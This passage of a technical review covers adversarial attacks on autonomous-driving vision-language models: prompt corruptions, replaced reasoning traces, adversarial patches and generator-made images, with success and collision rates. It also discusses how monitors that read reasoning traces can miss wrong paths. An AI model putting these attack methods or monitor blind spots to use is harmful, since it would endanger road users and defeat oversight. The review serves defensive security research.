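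They then falsified the motion data. Adding a sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average. To judge the size of the reaction, they divide the movement by what simple extrapolation would give:

$$\mathrm{RID}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert p_i-\tilde p_i\rVert}{\delta\,v_i\,T}$$

where $p_i$ and $\tilde p_i$ are the path's endpoints before and after the change, *δ* is the added fraction of speed, $v_i$ the car's speed and *T* the planning time. A value of 1 means that the path moved as far as the false speed would carry the car. Any planner should take its speed reading seriously, so 1 isn't alarming by itself. The model reached 1.00 with a 2% change but 2.17 with a 10% change, so it overreacted to the larger error.

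A second test mirrored the car's past sideways movement, so that a merge from the left looked like one from the right. The planned path reversed direction, but in every output the researchers checked by hand, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction. The tests involved no attacker, but someone who could falsify a car's motion data might produce the same result, and the written reasoning would not reveal it.

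### Contradictory reasons in a single scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) took one recorded scene, where the car accelerates straight through a green light, and replaced the reasoning trace with each of five false ones. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another described a red light that required immediate braking. The other three were instructions to accelerate hard, to turn left and to turn right. They also hid the images, the past motion or both, to test whether the text would influence the model more when it had less other input.

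| What the model received besides the trace | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Past motion only | No effect | Some effect |
| Neither | No effect | Clear effect |

OpenREAD, another driving VLA, can evidently use its trace, but the images override it. Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path whether its trace called for braking or a left turn, even without images or past motion to contradict the text. Chembu and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models. The false traces had no effect on these models when they had images, and without images their paths became unusable.

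The evidence is strong for this scene but limited for others. Chembu and colleagues judged the spread of the paths by eye, and an open road with a green light leaves little doubt about what to do. A false trace might have more influence where the images are ambiguous, such as at a junction where another driver may or may not give way.

Their larger benchmark gave a similar result. Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about cause and effect was almost unrelated to the accuracy of planned paths (a correlation of about −0.1). In another test, the prompt described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. ORION kept essentially the same path in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, changing its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. Chembu and colleagues count an unchanged path as a failure, which makes sense for a test of causal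 reasoning, but a car under attack may be safer if it ignores a written claim that its cameras contradict.

### Corrupted prompts on Alpamayo

The experiments so far replaced the reasoning directly, which an outside attacker usually can't do. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) instead corrupted the model's text prompt and left the images unchanged. It tested Alpamayo 1 (also called Alpamayo R1) and Alpamayo 1.5, which received additional reinforcement learning.

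The corruptions change capitalization, scramble words or add wrong characters, but keep the intended meaning. The attacker can't insert new instructions or look inside the model. Teymoorianfard and colleagues compare the corruptions to speech recognition errors, but apply them directly to the digital text rather than to audio. Their main tests use prompts of 29 tokens, the models' default length. If a car's software supplies that prompt as a fixed string, an attacker would need access to the software to change it.

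The open-loop test applied up to 100 corruptions to each of 195 recorded samples, stopping when one succeeded. A language model compared the new reasoning with the original on the object that mattered, its relation to the car, the risk it implied and the planned action. A path attack succeeded if it added more than one metre to the path error.

The closed-loop test used 50 clips in AlpaSim, where other road users follow their recordings. Each time the model ran, it received one random corruption, with no search for an effective one. For each moment *t*, the researchers calculated the excess deviation

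$$e_t=\lVert p'_t-p^{\text{human}}_t\rVert-\lVert p_t-p^{\text{human}}_t\rVert$$

where $p'_t$ is the car's position with corrupted prompts, $p_t$ its position with clean ones and $p^{\text{human}}_t$ the recorded human position. The attack succeeded if the excess stayed above half a metre for at least four consecutive steps.

| Successful attacks | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, reasoning | 76–89% | 42–63% |
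| Open-loop, path | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Closed-loop, reasoning | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Closed-loop, path | 72% | 48% |

The ranges cover the separate points of comparison and an overall score. An appendix gives higher closed-loop rates for reasoning, 76% to 90% across the two models, and the two sets of figures don't match.

Success was defined differently in closed-loop driving, so the higher path rates there don't necessarily mean that the attacks worked better. A closed-loop attack counted as successful if the excess reached half a metre at any point in the clip, and small errors had time to build up. With a three-metre threshold, the closed-loop rates fell to 32% and 20%.

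Repeated attempts also inflate the open-loop rates. If each corruption had a 2% chance of changing the reasoning, and attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 87% of the time. Alpamayo also chooses its words partly at random, so even the clean prompt might sometimes produce a different explanation.

The closed-loop test has a similar difficulty. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the clean run's deviation so that normal drift doesn't count as an attack, but they say the simulator varies from run to run. If one clean run stays within 0.3 metres of the human driver and a second drifts to a steady one metre, the second has an excess of 0.7 metres and would count as a successful attack. A second clean run of all 50 clips would show how much of the 72% comes from this variation.

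### Collisions

A path attack in these tests can succeed without causing a crash. For Alpamayo 1, the attack moved the car far enough to count as a success in 36 of the 50 clips, but it added only about three or four collisions. In some clips the car also left the road or entered the wrong lane, and this happened 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average with corrupted prompts. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean prompts, and some corruptions made it do so less often.

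In open-loop tests, when an attack changed the content of Alpamayo 1's reasoning, the collision rate of the planned paths fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. When an attack moved the path, the rate rose by 5.8 points, to 15.6%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between how much the reasoning changed and how much the path changed.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

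Alpamayo 1.5 resisted most of the attacks better than the other model. Teymoorianfard and colleagues credit its reinforcement learning, but the two models may also differ in other ways, since only Alpamayo 1.5 accepts navigation commands. The researchers add that successful attacks on Alpamayo 1.5 can be more dangerous. In the open-loop test, successful path attacks raised its collision rate from zero to 10.7%, but with roughly 22 samples, that increase amounts to two or three collisions. The better resistance seems believable, but the claim about greater danger needs more data.

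It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning gives the reasoning more influence over the path. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare an Alpamayo model's explanations for 200 samples before and after this training. The planned path often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. According to Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo's training rewards agreement between the text and the path. A model can earn that reward by describing the path it would take anyway.

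Rewarding better reasoning may do more to tie the car's path to the written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues trained a planner with a reward for text that fits the scene and stays consistent from one step to the next. On artificial rare scenes, the planner responded to changes 1.6 times as well as an existing model. The loose link between reasoning and path may therefore result from current training rather than being built into VLAs.

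### The text filter

Teymoorianfard and colleagues propose a defence that cleans the prompt before it reaches the model. It converts the text to lower case, removes unusual characters and extra spaces, replaces misspelled words with the closest match from a short list, and then restores basic formatting. The filter uses fixed rules instead of another language model, so it adds almost no delay.

On Alpamayo 1, the filter cut the overall success rate of open-loop reasoning attacks from 83.6% to 42.8%. The researchers report that it also reduced path attacks considerably. A 42.8% success rate is surprisingly high for a filter meant to restore the original words. The filter may fail to repair some corruptions, or the model's own randomness may produce a different explanation at least once in 100 attempts.

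The filter doesn't address correctly spelled text with a false meaning, attackers who know its rules, or altered images. Words on a roadside sign reach the model through the camera, so the filter never processes them. If the prompt is a fixed string, developers could protect it more simply by checking that it hasn't changed.

### How a prompt can move the path without the reasoning

In *ReasonBreak*, corrupted prompt text moved Alpamayo's path, while in the replacement experiments, false reasoning barely affected it. These results are compatible because the prompt can affect the path without going through the written reasoning. Alpamayo's path generator works from the language model's internal state, which the prompt affects before the model writes any reasoning.

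Let $P(x,z)$ be the path that a model plans from input *x* and trace *z*, and let $x'$ and $z'$ be the corrupted versions. Three comparisons separate the possible routes:

| Comparison with $P(x,z)$ | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $P(x',z')$ | The whole effect of the attack |
| $P(x,z')$ | The effect of the changed reasoning alone |
| $P(x',z)$ | The effect of the corrupted input with the original reasoning |

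*ReasonBreak* measures the whole effect of corrupting the prompt, while the replacement experiments measure the effect of the reasoning alone. On Alpamayo 1.5, the whole effect is often noticeable and the effect of the reasoning seems small, so most of the whole effect probably doesn't come through the reasoning. Restoring the original trace while keeping the corrupted prompt would test this directly. Small effects of the reasoning could still add up over many steps, which single-plan experiments wouldn't reveal.

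Another result from *ReasonBreak* supports this explanation. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1 correctly spelled malicious instructions, it largely ignored them, and its path error was slightly lower than with the normal prompt. When they corrupted the spelling, the attack moved the path in 35% of samples with malicious instructions and 34% with neutral ones. The model seems to react more to the unusual spelling than to the prompt's meaning.

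Some evidence suggests that written reasoning does affect what a model does. OpenREAD followed false reasoning when it had no images. Teymoorianfard and colleagues cite TRAP, an attack on robots that handle objects, in which corrupted reasoning changed the robots' actions. That attack needed access to the model's internals, and a robot arm may depend on its written plan more than a driving model does.

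### Reading the trace as a safeguard

Developers hope that people or software can monitor a car by reading its explanations. In the test with mirrored motion data, a monitor that read only the text would have found nothing wrong while the car planned to turn the wrong way. Attacks on reasoning changed Alpamayo 1's explanation in about half of the clips but increased collisions in only a few, so a monitor that stopped the car after every changed explanation would cause many needless stops.

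Comparing the text with the path works better. Foutter and colleagues divide a trace into a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, then check five links:

- the description against the observation
- the justification against the description
- the manoeuvre against the justification
- the path against the manoeuvre
- the path against the justification

A trace must pass every check. The last two checks would catch the mirrored turn, because the path contradicts the text. Both work even if the reasoning doesn't steer the car, so a monitor can still be useful in that case.

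Foutter and colleagues point out that passing all five checks doesn't prove that the path came from the reasoning. An attack that corrupts the text and the path in the same way is a bigger security problem. If an altered image hides a pedestrian, the model may describe an empty crossing, decide to proceed and plan a path across it. Only the first check can catch this, and a monitor that shares the driving model's image encoder may miss the pedestrian too.

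### Planners that take an explicit command

A single VLA can ignore its reasoning because the part that produces the path has other information. Senna's planner also has its own camera input, but it learned to rely on the manoeuvre command as a separate input, and tests of Senna and Senna-2 showed that this command affects how the car drives. A false command could therefore influence these planners much more than a false explanation influences Alpamayo.

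The command is separate from the explanation. A language module could write several sentences of reasoning and then choose "decelerate" directly from the image. Replacing the reasoning might then have no effect on the command, even though replacing the command would change the path. Researchers would need to test separately whether the reasoning affects the command and whether the command affects the path, along with Senna-2's third link through the language model's internal state. A monitor for such a system should at least check the command that the planner receives, since an attack can change it while the explanation still reads correctly.

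## Simulated driving under attack

Recorded drives can show that a bad plan would hit a pedestrian if the car followed it to the end, but closed-loop driving is needed to show whether the car follows it that far.

### How an error grows or fades

Let $e_t$ be the car's distance from where it should be at step *t*. A very simple model of closed-loop driving is

$$e_{t+1}=\lambda\,e_t+d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the push from the attack and *λ* is the share of the error left after the system has corrected itself. Suppose an attack pushes the car 0.1 metres sideways at each of ten steps and then stops. If *λ* is 0.9, the car is 0.65 metres off course after the ten steps and 0.23 metres off after ten more. If *λ* is 1.1, the car is 1.6 metres off when the attack stops, and ten clean steps later it is 4.1 metres off. *λ* can exceed 1 if the system steers worse from unfamiliar positions.

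A roadside patch acts only while the camera can see it, and how long that lasts depends on the car's speed. At 30 km/h, a car that first sees a patch from 30 metres away passes it in 3.6 seconds. If the patch makes the car speed up, it leaves the view sooner. If it makes the car stop, it may stay in view, and the car may never get the clean image it needs to set off again.

### Stopping a car and steering it

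In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of attack on NEAT, TCP and Rails, three driving systems without a language model. All three come from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, and the researchers did not change the systems' code. The attacker knows the weights of the driving network but not the rest of the system, and can only place a patch in the scene.

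Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three systems. On TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor one computed without allowing for the simulator's lighting had any effect. Three repeats gave the same result. The researchers switched off realistic lighting on the patch itself, which made the attack easier.

The steering patches all failed at first. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's network plan a path to the left, but the car didn't steer that way. TCP and NEAT compare the network's path with the GPS direction of the next point on the route, and steer by GPS if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues disabled this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT followed its normal course even without the rule, probably because of the controller that converts the path into steering. With the rule off, a constant false direction that the researchers entered by hand did get past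 NEAT's controller. By their count, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

The rule works because the route independently shows where the car should be heading. It doesn't show whether something is blocking the road, which may be why nothing overruled the false stops. The experiments used only two locations, so they show that these safeguards can withstand an attack, but not how often they would.

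### Patches on a bus shelter and a billboard

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, March 2026) compares three driving models in CARLA. Dolphins' language model can draw on image features while generating text. The version of OmniDrive tested converts image features directly into tokens. LeapVAD lists the objects that matter, then chooses an action.

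In the crosswalk scenario, the car approaches at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. The patch covers a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter and is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. When the car is ten metres from the crossing, the patch takes up 5% to 7% of the image width. In the highway scenario, the car travels at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right. The patch measures two metres by one on a billboard and is meant to make the model recommend a right turn.

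The attacker has to place the patch on the existing panel, and its pattern must use printable colours and change fairly smoothly from pixel to pixel. While searching for a pattern, the researchers shifted the patch by up to five pixels and slightly varied its brightness and contrast. Those changes are small compared with the ones a camera records as a car drives past.

The query-only search uses the natural evolution strategies described earlier. For a smoothly varying error, Fernandez and colleagues turn the model's answer and the false answer they want into vectors with CLIP's text encoder:

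$$L=1-\cos(e_{\text{answer}},\,e_{\text{target}})$$

A patch that moves the wording slightly towards the target lowers *L*, even if the recommended action hasn't changed yet. The search reportedly takes about 6,000 queries per patch. That figure doesn't count the five altered views of each candidate patch. If each view needed its own query, the total would be about 30,000. The description of the search mentions querying only Dolphins, so the patches tested on the other two models may not have been computed for those models.

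| Model | Unsafe advice, crosswalk | Unsafe advice, highway | Unsafe advice, clean | Mentions pedestrian | Mentions barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% | 92.3 → 21.2% | 88.5 → 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% | 89.7 → 34.8% | 91.2 → 58.3% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% | 94.6 → 48.2% | 87.4 → 52.1% |

All the figures are shares of frames. The effect is large, but the paper reports no test with a random pattern or an ordinary advertisement on the same panel, so some of the unsafe advice could come simply from a bright new object being there.

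The patches often worked even when the model still mentioned the danger. On the highway, LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of attacked frames and recommended turning towards it in 81.7%. These add up to 133.8%, so it did both in at least a third of the frames. The same calculation gives at least 17% for the pedestrian, but that figure is less reliable because the keyword search for mentions included "crossing". A statement such as "the crossing is clear" would count as a mention of the pedestrian.

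### How long the failures lasted

The longest unbroken run of unsafe answers averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scenario, which is three to four seconds at one frame every half second. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack. At this sampling rate, five frames take two seconds or more, so such a filter would also be too slow for a real emergency.

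The highway durations don't quite fit the scenario. The patch becomes visible at about 80 metres, and a car at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, which allows seven frames, but LeapVAD's highway runs averaged 7.8 frames. Either the car drove more slowly than described or the researchers took frames from a longer stretch.

At the crosswalk, the patches worked best between 10 and 25 metres. LeapVAD gave unsafe advice less often close up, in 45% to 62.5% of frames between 3 and 7.5 metres. This recovery would come barely in time, because a car at 30 km/h needs just under 6 metres to stop with the brakes assumed in the crossing example. Correct advice at 10 metres would leave half a second to act on it, and at 7.5 metres a fifth of a second.

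### Whether the answers moved the car

In the procedure Fernandez and colleagues describe, the simulator captures a sequence of frames, the models process them, and the researchers score the answers. This is not a closed-loop experiment, although they call it one. The text answers would need an adapter like the one in *Bench2ADVLM* (2025) to move the car, and they don't describe one. They also don't report whether the car collided with anything or completed its route.

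The results also suggest that the car did not follow the model's commands. The researchers sample frames until the car has passed the patch, but a car that obeyed a right turn in four out of five frames on the highway would probably have hit the barrier before then. The group's follow-up study, published in April 2026, describes recording the scenes and then querying each model on them, and refers to "recorded driving runs".

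By the definitions used here, this is most likely an open-loop test on simulated images. It goes further than a test on single photographs by showing that one poster can keep corrupting the advice as a camera approaches. But the car in the images doesn't act on the advice. If it accelerated or turned, its camera would view the poster from other distances and angles, and the failure could last longer or end sooner.

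### LeapVAD's two processes

LeapVAD has a fast "heuristic" process and a slow "analytic" one. Fernandez and colleagues don't report separate results for the two, so their results don't show directly whether the analytic process can correct the heuristic one. LeapVAD's design suggests that the analytic process could not have helped.

In *LeapVAD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the heuristic process makes every driving decision during testing. As in its predecessor, LeapAD, the analytic process starts only after a failure, here an accident. A recorded approach contains no accident caused by the model's advice, so the analytic process would never have started unless the researchers changed the design, and it neither corrected the heuristic process nor failed along with it.

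Running it at every step might not help much either, because both processes get their description of the scene from the same vision-language model. If that description omits the pedestrian, careful reasoning can still lead to a decision to accelerate.

The heuristic process does have one partly separate source of information. It retrieves similar cases from memory using a second image network, which takes the camera image and the car's own state as input, not the text. In principle, this network could match the scene to earlier ones where the car braked. In the March tests, however, LeapVAD's runs of wrong answers were longer than the other models', and every trial had at least five in a row. Fernandez and colleagues think the memory is the cause, which is plausible if neighbouring frames retrieve the same misleading cases, but they didn't test LeapVAD without it. According to *Continuously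 Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (2024), LeapAD makes two decisions a second. If LeapVAD does the same, seven or eight attacked frames mean seven or eight wrong decisions in a row.

After a crash in the simulator, the analytic process would receive the stored descriptions and decisions along with information about the accident. That information could show that the car hit a pedestrian the descriptions omitted, and the process could then save a sensible correction. On a real road, the same information would have to come from something other than the deceived model.

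### Patches made for one model and shown to another

The follow-up study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, uses the same three models and the same two scenarios. Fernandez and colleagues computed one patch for each model and tested each patch on all three. The table gives the share of frames in which the model produced the intended unsafe advice, first for the crosswalk and then for the highway.

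| Patch computed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 / 78.3% | 58.3 / 61.7% | 62.1 / 65.4% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 / 64.2% | 84.4 / 85.7% | 68.5 / 70.8% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 / 68.1% | 72.1 / 74.3% | 71.7 / 73.9% |

An attacker who doesn't know which of these models a car uses would still cause unsafe advice in more than half of the frames. A universal patch, computed on all three models at once, succeeded in 64% to 70%. As in the March study, the baseline was a scene with no patch, so some of the apparent transfer could be the models reacting similarly to any unusual poster.

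To compare the models, Fernandez and colleagues define a transfer rate, with *i* for the model the patch was made for and *j* for the model under test:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}}$$

For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive at the crosswalk, the ratio is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01. The paper gives 0.85, which matches 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's own 84.4. The highway table has the same error. The paper ranks Dolphins as the most exposed to other models' patches, with an average of 0.82, and OmniDrive as the least, with 0.81. With the correct value, OmniDrive's average rises to 0.89, making it the most exposed.

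Even the corrected ranking probably means little. At the crosswalk, the average success rate of other models' patches was 63% on Dolphins and 65% on each of the other two models. Each figure comes from five trials of 8 to 12 frames, so a single frame changes it by about two percentage points.

The researchers say that Dolphins and LeapVAD are especially vulnerable to each other's patches because both use image encoders based on CLIP, while OmniDrive uses a variant called EVA-CLIP. The results support this in only one direction. The Dolphins patch worked slightly better on LeapVAD than on OmniDrive, but the LeapVAD patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins.

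The two studies also report different results for the same attack. At the crosswalk, OmniDrive gave unsafe advice in 71.8% of frames in the March paper and 84.4% in the April one. The April paper also reports 89.1% from a separate frame-by-frame measurement, though the definition appears to be the same.

### Whether several models in one car would fail together

A developer might put two different models in one car and let it proceed only when both agree that the road is clear. What matters then is how often both are wrong about the same frame, and transfer rates don't give this directly. They do set limits. If models *A* and *B* are wrong in shares *a* and *b* of the frames, then

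$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\ \le\ P(\text{both wrong})\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

With the Dolphins patch at the crosswalk, Dolphins is wrong in 76.0% of frames and OmniDrive in 58.3%, so the share of frames in which both are wrong is between 34% and 58%. Across all the pairs and patches, the lower limit of this share ranges from 20% to 53%, so two of these models would often fail together even in the most favourable case.

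The possible range is much wider with three models. Under the Dolphins patch, all three could be wrong together in anywhere from 0% to 58% of frames. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong in 28% of frames.

Fernandez and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded in 58% to 64% of frames when they combined the models' answers. They don't describe the rule they used to combine them, and the choice of rule makes a big difference. A majority vote is a poor choice when each model is wrong more than half the time. Under the Dolphins patch, the majority would be wrong in 73% of frames even if the models' errors were independent. Accepting only the more cautious advice, as the third planner does in the crossing example, works far better against this attack.

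In all of these cases, language models check other language models. A dual-system design instead checks the language model against a planner trained for a different task, perhaps with different sensors, so the two may make fewer of the same errors.

### Adversarial Flow Matching

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked SimLingo, a VLA, while it drove in the CARLA simulator. They also attacked TransFuser, a planner without a language model that combines camera images with lidar, but only on recorded data.

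Their method, AFM, uses an image generator instead of adding noise directly to the pixels. A flow-matching generator learns how to move from random noise to a realistic image, and this version makes the whole move in one step. AFM compresses the camera image into a code, runs the generator backwards to find the noise *z* that corresponds to it, and makes two small changes:

$$z_{\text{adv}}=(z+\delta_z)-\big(u(z+\delta_z)+\delta_u\big)$$

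Here *u* is the movement the generator has learned, $\delta_z$ changes the starting point, and $\delta_u$ changes the movement. AFM then turns $z_{\text{adv}}$ back into an image. It adjusts $\delta_z$ and $\delta_u$ to move the target's image features as far as possible from their clean values, with extra weight on the road and on the areas the model attends to most. The image still looks natural because a generator produces it.

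Zeng and colleagues call this a gray-box attack. In their main tests, the attacker uses the gradients of the target's own Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but not those of the parts after it. Their claim that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer is true only of their transfer tests.

In the closed-loop test, SimLingo drove 10 of the Bench2Drive routes. The researchers altered the camera feed digitally once every ten frames.

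| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes with a blocked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 7 of 10 |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 7 of 10 |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 7 of 10 |
| PerC-AL | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 5 of 10 |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 6 of 10 |

The simulator results are clear evidence that altered images can make a VLA crash. Without an attack, the car finished every route and hit nothing. With the AFM attack, it completed about a sixth of the route and had 1.5 collisions on average.

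Zeng and colleagues argue that AFM is more dangerous than DiffAttack and NCF because it sends the car off the road, while the other two mostly leave it stationary. The off-road rate supports this, but FGSM and PGD, which are much simpler, caused more collisions. AFM's advantage for an attacker is that its changes are harder to notice. Its images scored 0.96 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.51 for FGSM and 0.56 for PGD.

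An attack's effect can change greatly in closed-loop driving. NCF, which alters colours, was the weakest attack on SimLingo on recorded data, succeeding in 32% of daytime samples and 25% of night-time ones. When NCF was used in the simulator, the car never set off. A stationary car keeps getting nearly the same view, so one mistake can repeat indefinitely. It is still odd that the car never moved, since nine out of ten frames were supposedly clean, and the paper doesn't explain this.

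The closed-loop results also lack a control run in which images are compressed and rebuilt but not attacked. AFM compresses and rebuilds every image it alters, which alone might disturb SimLingo a little, and the control run would show how much.

An attacker would have trouble repeating the test on a road, because computing one altered image took about 6.7 seconds on a desktop graphics card and only a simulator can be paused that long between frames. Zeng and colleagues suggest computing a few images in advance for critical moments, or printing the pattern on a billboard, but they tested neither.

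### Transfer between SimLingo and TransFuser

The transfer tests resemble the situation in a dual-system design, where an attack on the language half may or may not affect the planner. An attack counts as successful if the planned path leads to a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the lane. When Zeng and colleagues computed AFM images on SimLingo and gave them to TransFuser, 12.8% of the attacks succeeded, and the planned path moved by half a metre on average. The other methods succeeded in 3% to 13% of cases. When the images were computed on TransFuser and given to SimLingo, AFM succeeded in 46.7% of cases and PGD in 50.7%.

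The low figure is encouraging for pairing a VLA with a planner like TransFuser. The two use different image networks, and TransFuser also uses lidar, which the attack does not alter. Either difference could explain the resistance.

The high figure is harder to trust. NCF images computed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 45% of cases, noticeably more often than NCF images computed on SimLingo itself. An attack transferred from another model shouldn't succeed more often than a direct one. SimLingo may do worse on the images used for this test, which would raise every method's success rate. Consistent with this, all six methods fell between 45% and 51%. The paper doesn't report SimLingo's failure rate on the same images without an attack, which would settle the question.

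The tests in both directions are open-loop, and TransFuser never drove under attack in this study. *AD²* (2026) attacks TransFuser and a similar planner, InterFuser, in a closed loop, but neither planner has a language module.

### The missing comparison

Searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that attacks a paired language module and planner in a closed loop and compares the result with the planner alone, though one may exist elsewhere. In a review from the same month, Bin Jahlan and colleagues also describe the evidence as fragmented and say that no single study covers changes over time, the attacker's access and the whole path to vehicle control.

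It isn't known whether adding a language module makes a car easier or harder to attack. Wong and colleagues' experiment with TCP is the closest example of how to find out. They ran the same attack on the same road with a safeguard on and then off, and the difference in results showed the safeguard's effect.

For a dual-system design, researchers would drive the same routes with the full system and with the planner alone, each with clean images and under attack. If *C* is the collision rate, the extra harm that comes from the pairing is

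$$\Delta=(C_{\text{pair, attack}}-C_{\text{pair, clean}})-(C_{\text{planner, attack}}-C_{\text{planner, clean}})$$

Suppose an attack raises the pair's collision rate from 2% to 8% and the planner's from 6% to 10%. Then Δ is 2 points, because the pair's rate rises by 6 points and the planner's by 4. The pair is still safer under attack, at 8% compared with the planner's 10%. A study would have to report all four rates, since Δ alone could make the safer system look worse.

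A planner that has learned to expect a manoeuvre from the language module may drive badly without one, even on clean images, so testing the planner alone could be misleading. Researchers could train a second planner that never receives a message, or give the original planner the message from a matching clean run while the cameras show the attacked scene. The second option would separate errors caused by the message from errors caused by the planner's own view of the scene.

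Researchers should test attacks on the language module, on the planner and on both, and compare each with a random pattern of the same size. They should record the language module's message, the planner's path and the car's motion to find where an error stops spreading.

Several systems could be used for this test. AdaDrive already drives in CARLA, and its scores with and without its language model are published. *VLMPlanner* (2025) compares planners with and without a vision-language model in closed-loop driving, so only the attack would need to be added. The model raises the score on difficult scenes by one or two points. DualDriveVLA, described in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026), first plans a path with a vision-only branch, scores it, and calls the language branch only if the score is too low, which happens in about 15% of scenarios. An attack that raised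 the score of a bad path would prevent the language branch from being called, so the test could also measure that weakness. DualDriveVLA's published results come from NAVSIM, so it would first have to run in a simulator where its plans move the car.

The number of runs needed may be the main obstacle. Distinguishing a collision rate of 5% from one of 15% with reasonable confidence takes about 140 runs of each system, and distinguishing 8% from 10% takes about 3,200. Zeng and colleagues' closed-loop test had ten routes per attack, enough to show that a car stops finishing its routes but far too few to detect a moderate difference between two designs.

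## Simulated driving in threat-critical scenes

A driving model can crash in a simulator even with clean images if the traffic around it is dangerous enough. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) describes the behaviour of driving VLAs in threat-critical scenes as understudied, even though many of these models score well on ordinary benchmarks.

Researchers build threat-critical scenes from hand-written rules or accident records, with language models, or by questioning the model under test. A crash counts against the model only if a better driver could have avoided it.

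### Rules and avoidable crashes

A designer who works with rules fixes the danger in advance, for example by making a pedestrian step out when the car is *d* metres away. To stop in time, the car needs

$$d = v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time the system takes to react and *b* the braking. At 15 m/s, with the brakes assumed in the crossing example, that is 19 metres for a system that reacts at once and 26 metres for one that takes half a second. If the pedestrian steps out at 10 metres, every system hits them, and the collision shows nothing about the model. At 40 metres, almost any working system stops. Between 19 and 26 metres the result depends mainly on reaction time, which favours a planner that doesn't wait for a language model.

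Scenes scripted by rules are easy to repeat. Bench2Drive's 220 routes cover 44 categories of scenario, according to *BLUE* (2026), or five routes per category on average. But such a set contains only the dangers its designers thought of. Other methods search for dangerous scenes by shifting another vehicle's path and keeping the shifts that bring the car closer to a crash. The search changes the traffic without tampering with the camera images, so the result still counts as a threat-critical scene. However, it can produce scenes in which no driver could avoid a crash.

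Some methods start from recorded drives. *BranchDrive* (2026) explains that ScenarioNet converts driving logs into scenes that a simulator can replay. *ReactBench-AD* describes NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM, which also rebuild the camera images, so a simulated car can leave the recorded path and still receive realistic pictures.

### Accident records and real footage

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has sorted crashes by what happened just before them, such as a driver running a red light or turning left across traffic. In *WaymoQA*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used 47 of these pre-crash types to find dangerous moments in Waymo's recorded drives. People made the final selection and wrote 35,000 questions and answers.

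GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, answered 75.7% of image questions correctly in normal scenes and 64.5% in dangerous ones. With video, its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 61.6%. Human experts scored about 96% in both kinds of scene, so the questions about danger weren't harder for people. The accuracy of OpenDriveVLA, a driving model, fell from 67.9% to 47.5% on video but rose slightly on images, from 54.9% to 56.0%.

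Some of the questions come in pairs, because avoiding one danger can create another. For example, a car that crosses the centre line to pass a parked motorcycle may meet oncoming traffic. GPT-5.2 answered 67.8% of these paired questions correctly, and it answered both questions correctly in 60.9% of pairs.

*Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DVBench, a benchmark of about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on five-second clips from a US study that recorded real drivers, including their crashes and near-crashes. A model passes a question only if it picks the right answer every time the options are reordered. The best of 14 models passed 35.7% of the questions, or 36.8% when given explanations of driving terms. The same model scored 45.0% when asked each question only once. All of the models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence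 of how current models perform.

Both benchmarks test a model's answers about footage of human driving, so the answers don't affect what the car does. Yu and colleagues also ran a small closed-loop test in Bench2Drive. After training on WaymoQA, a model completed two of 12 random routes and two of 16 dangerous routes, up from one in each set. They treat this result as preliminary, which seems right for a gain of one route per set.

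### ScenGE: a language model and a search

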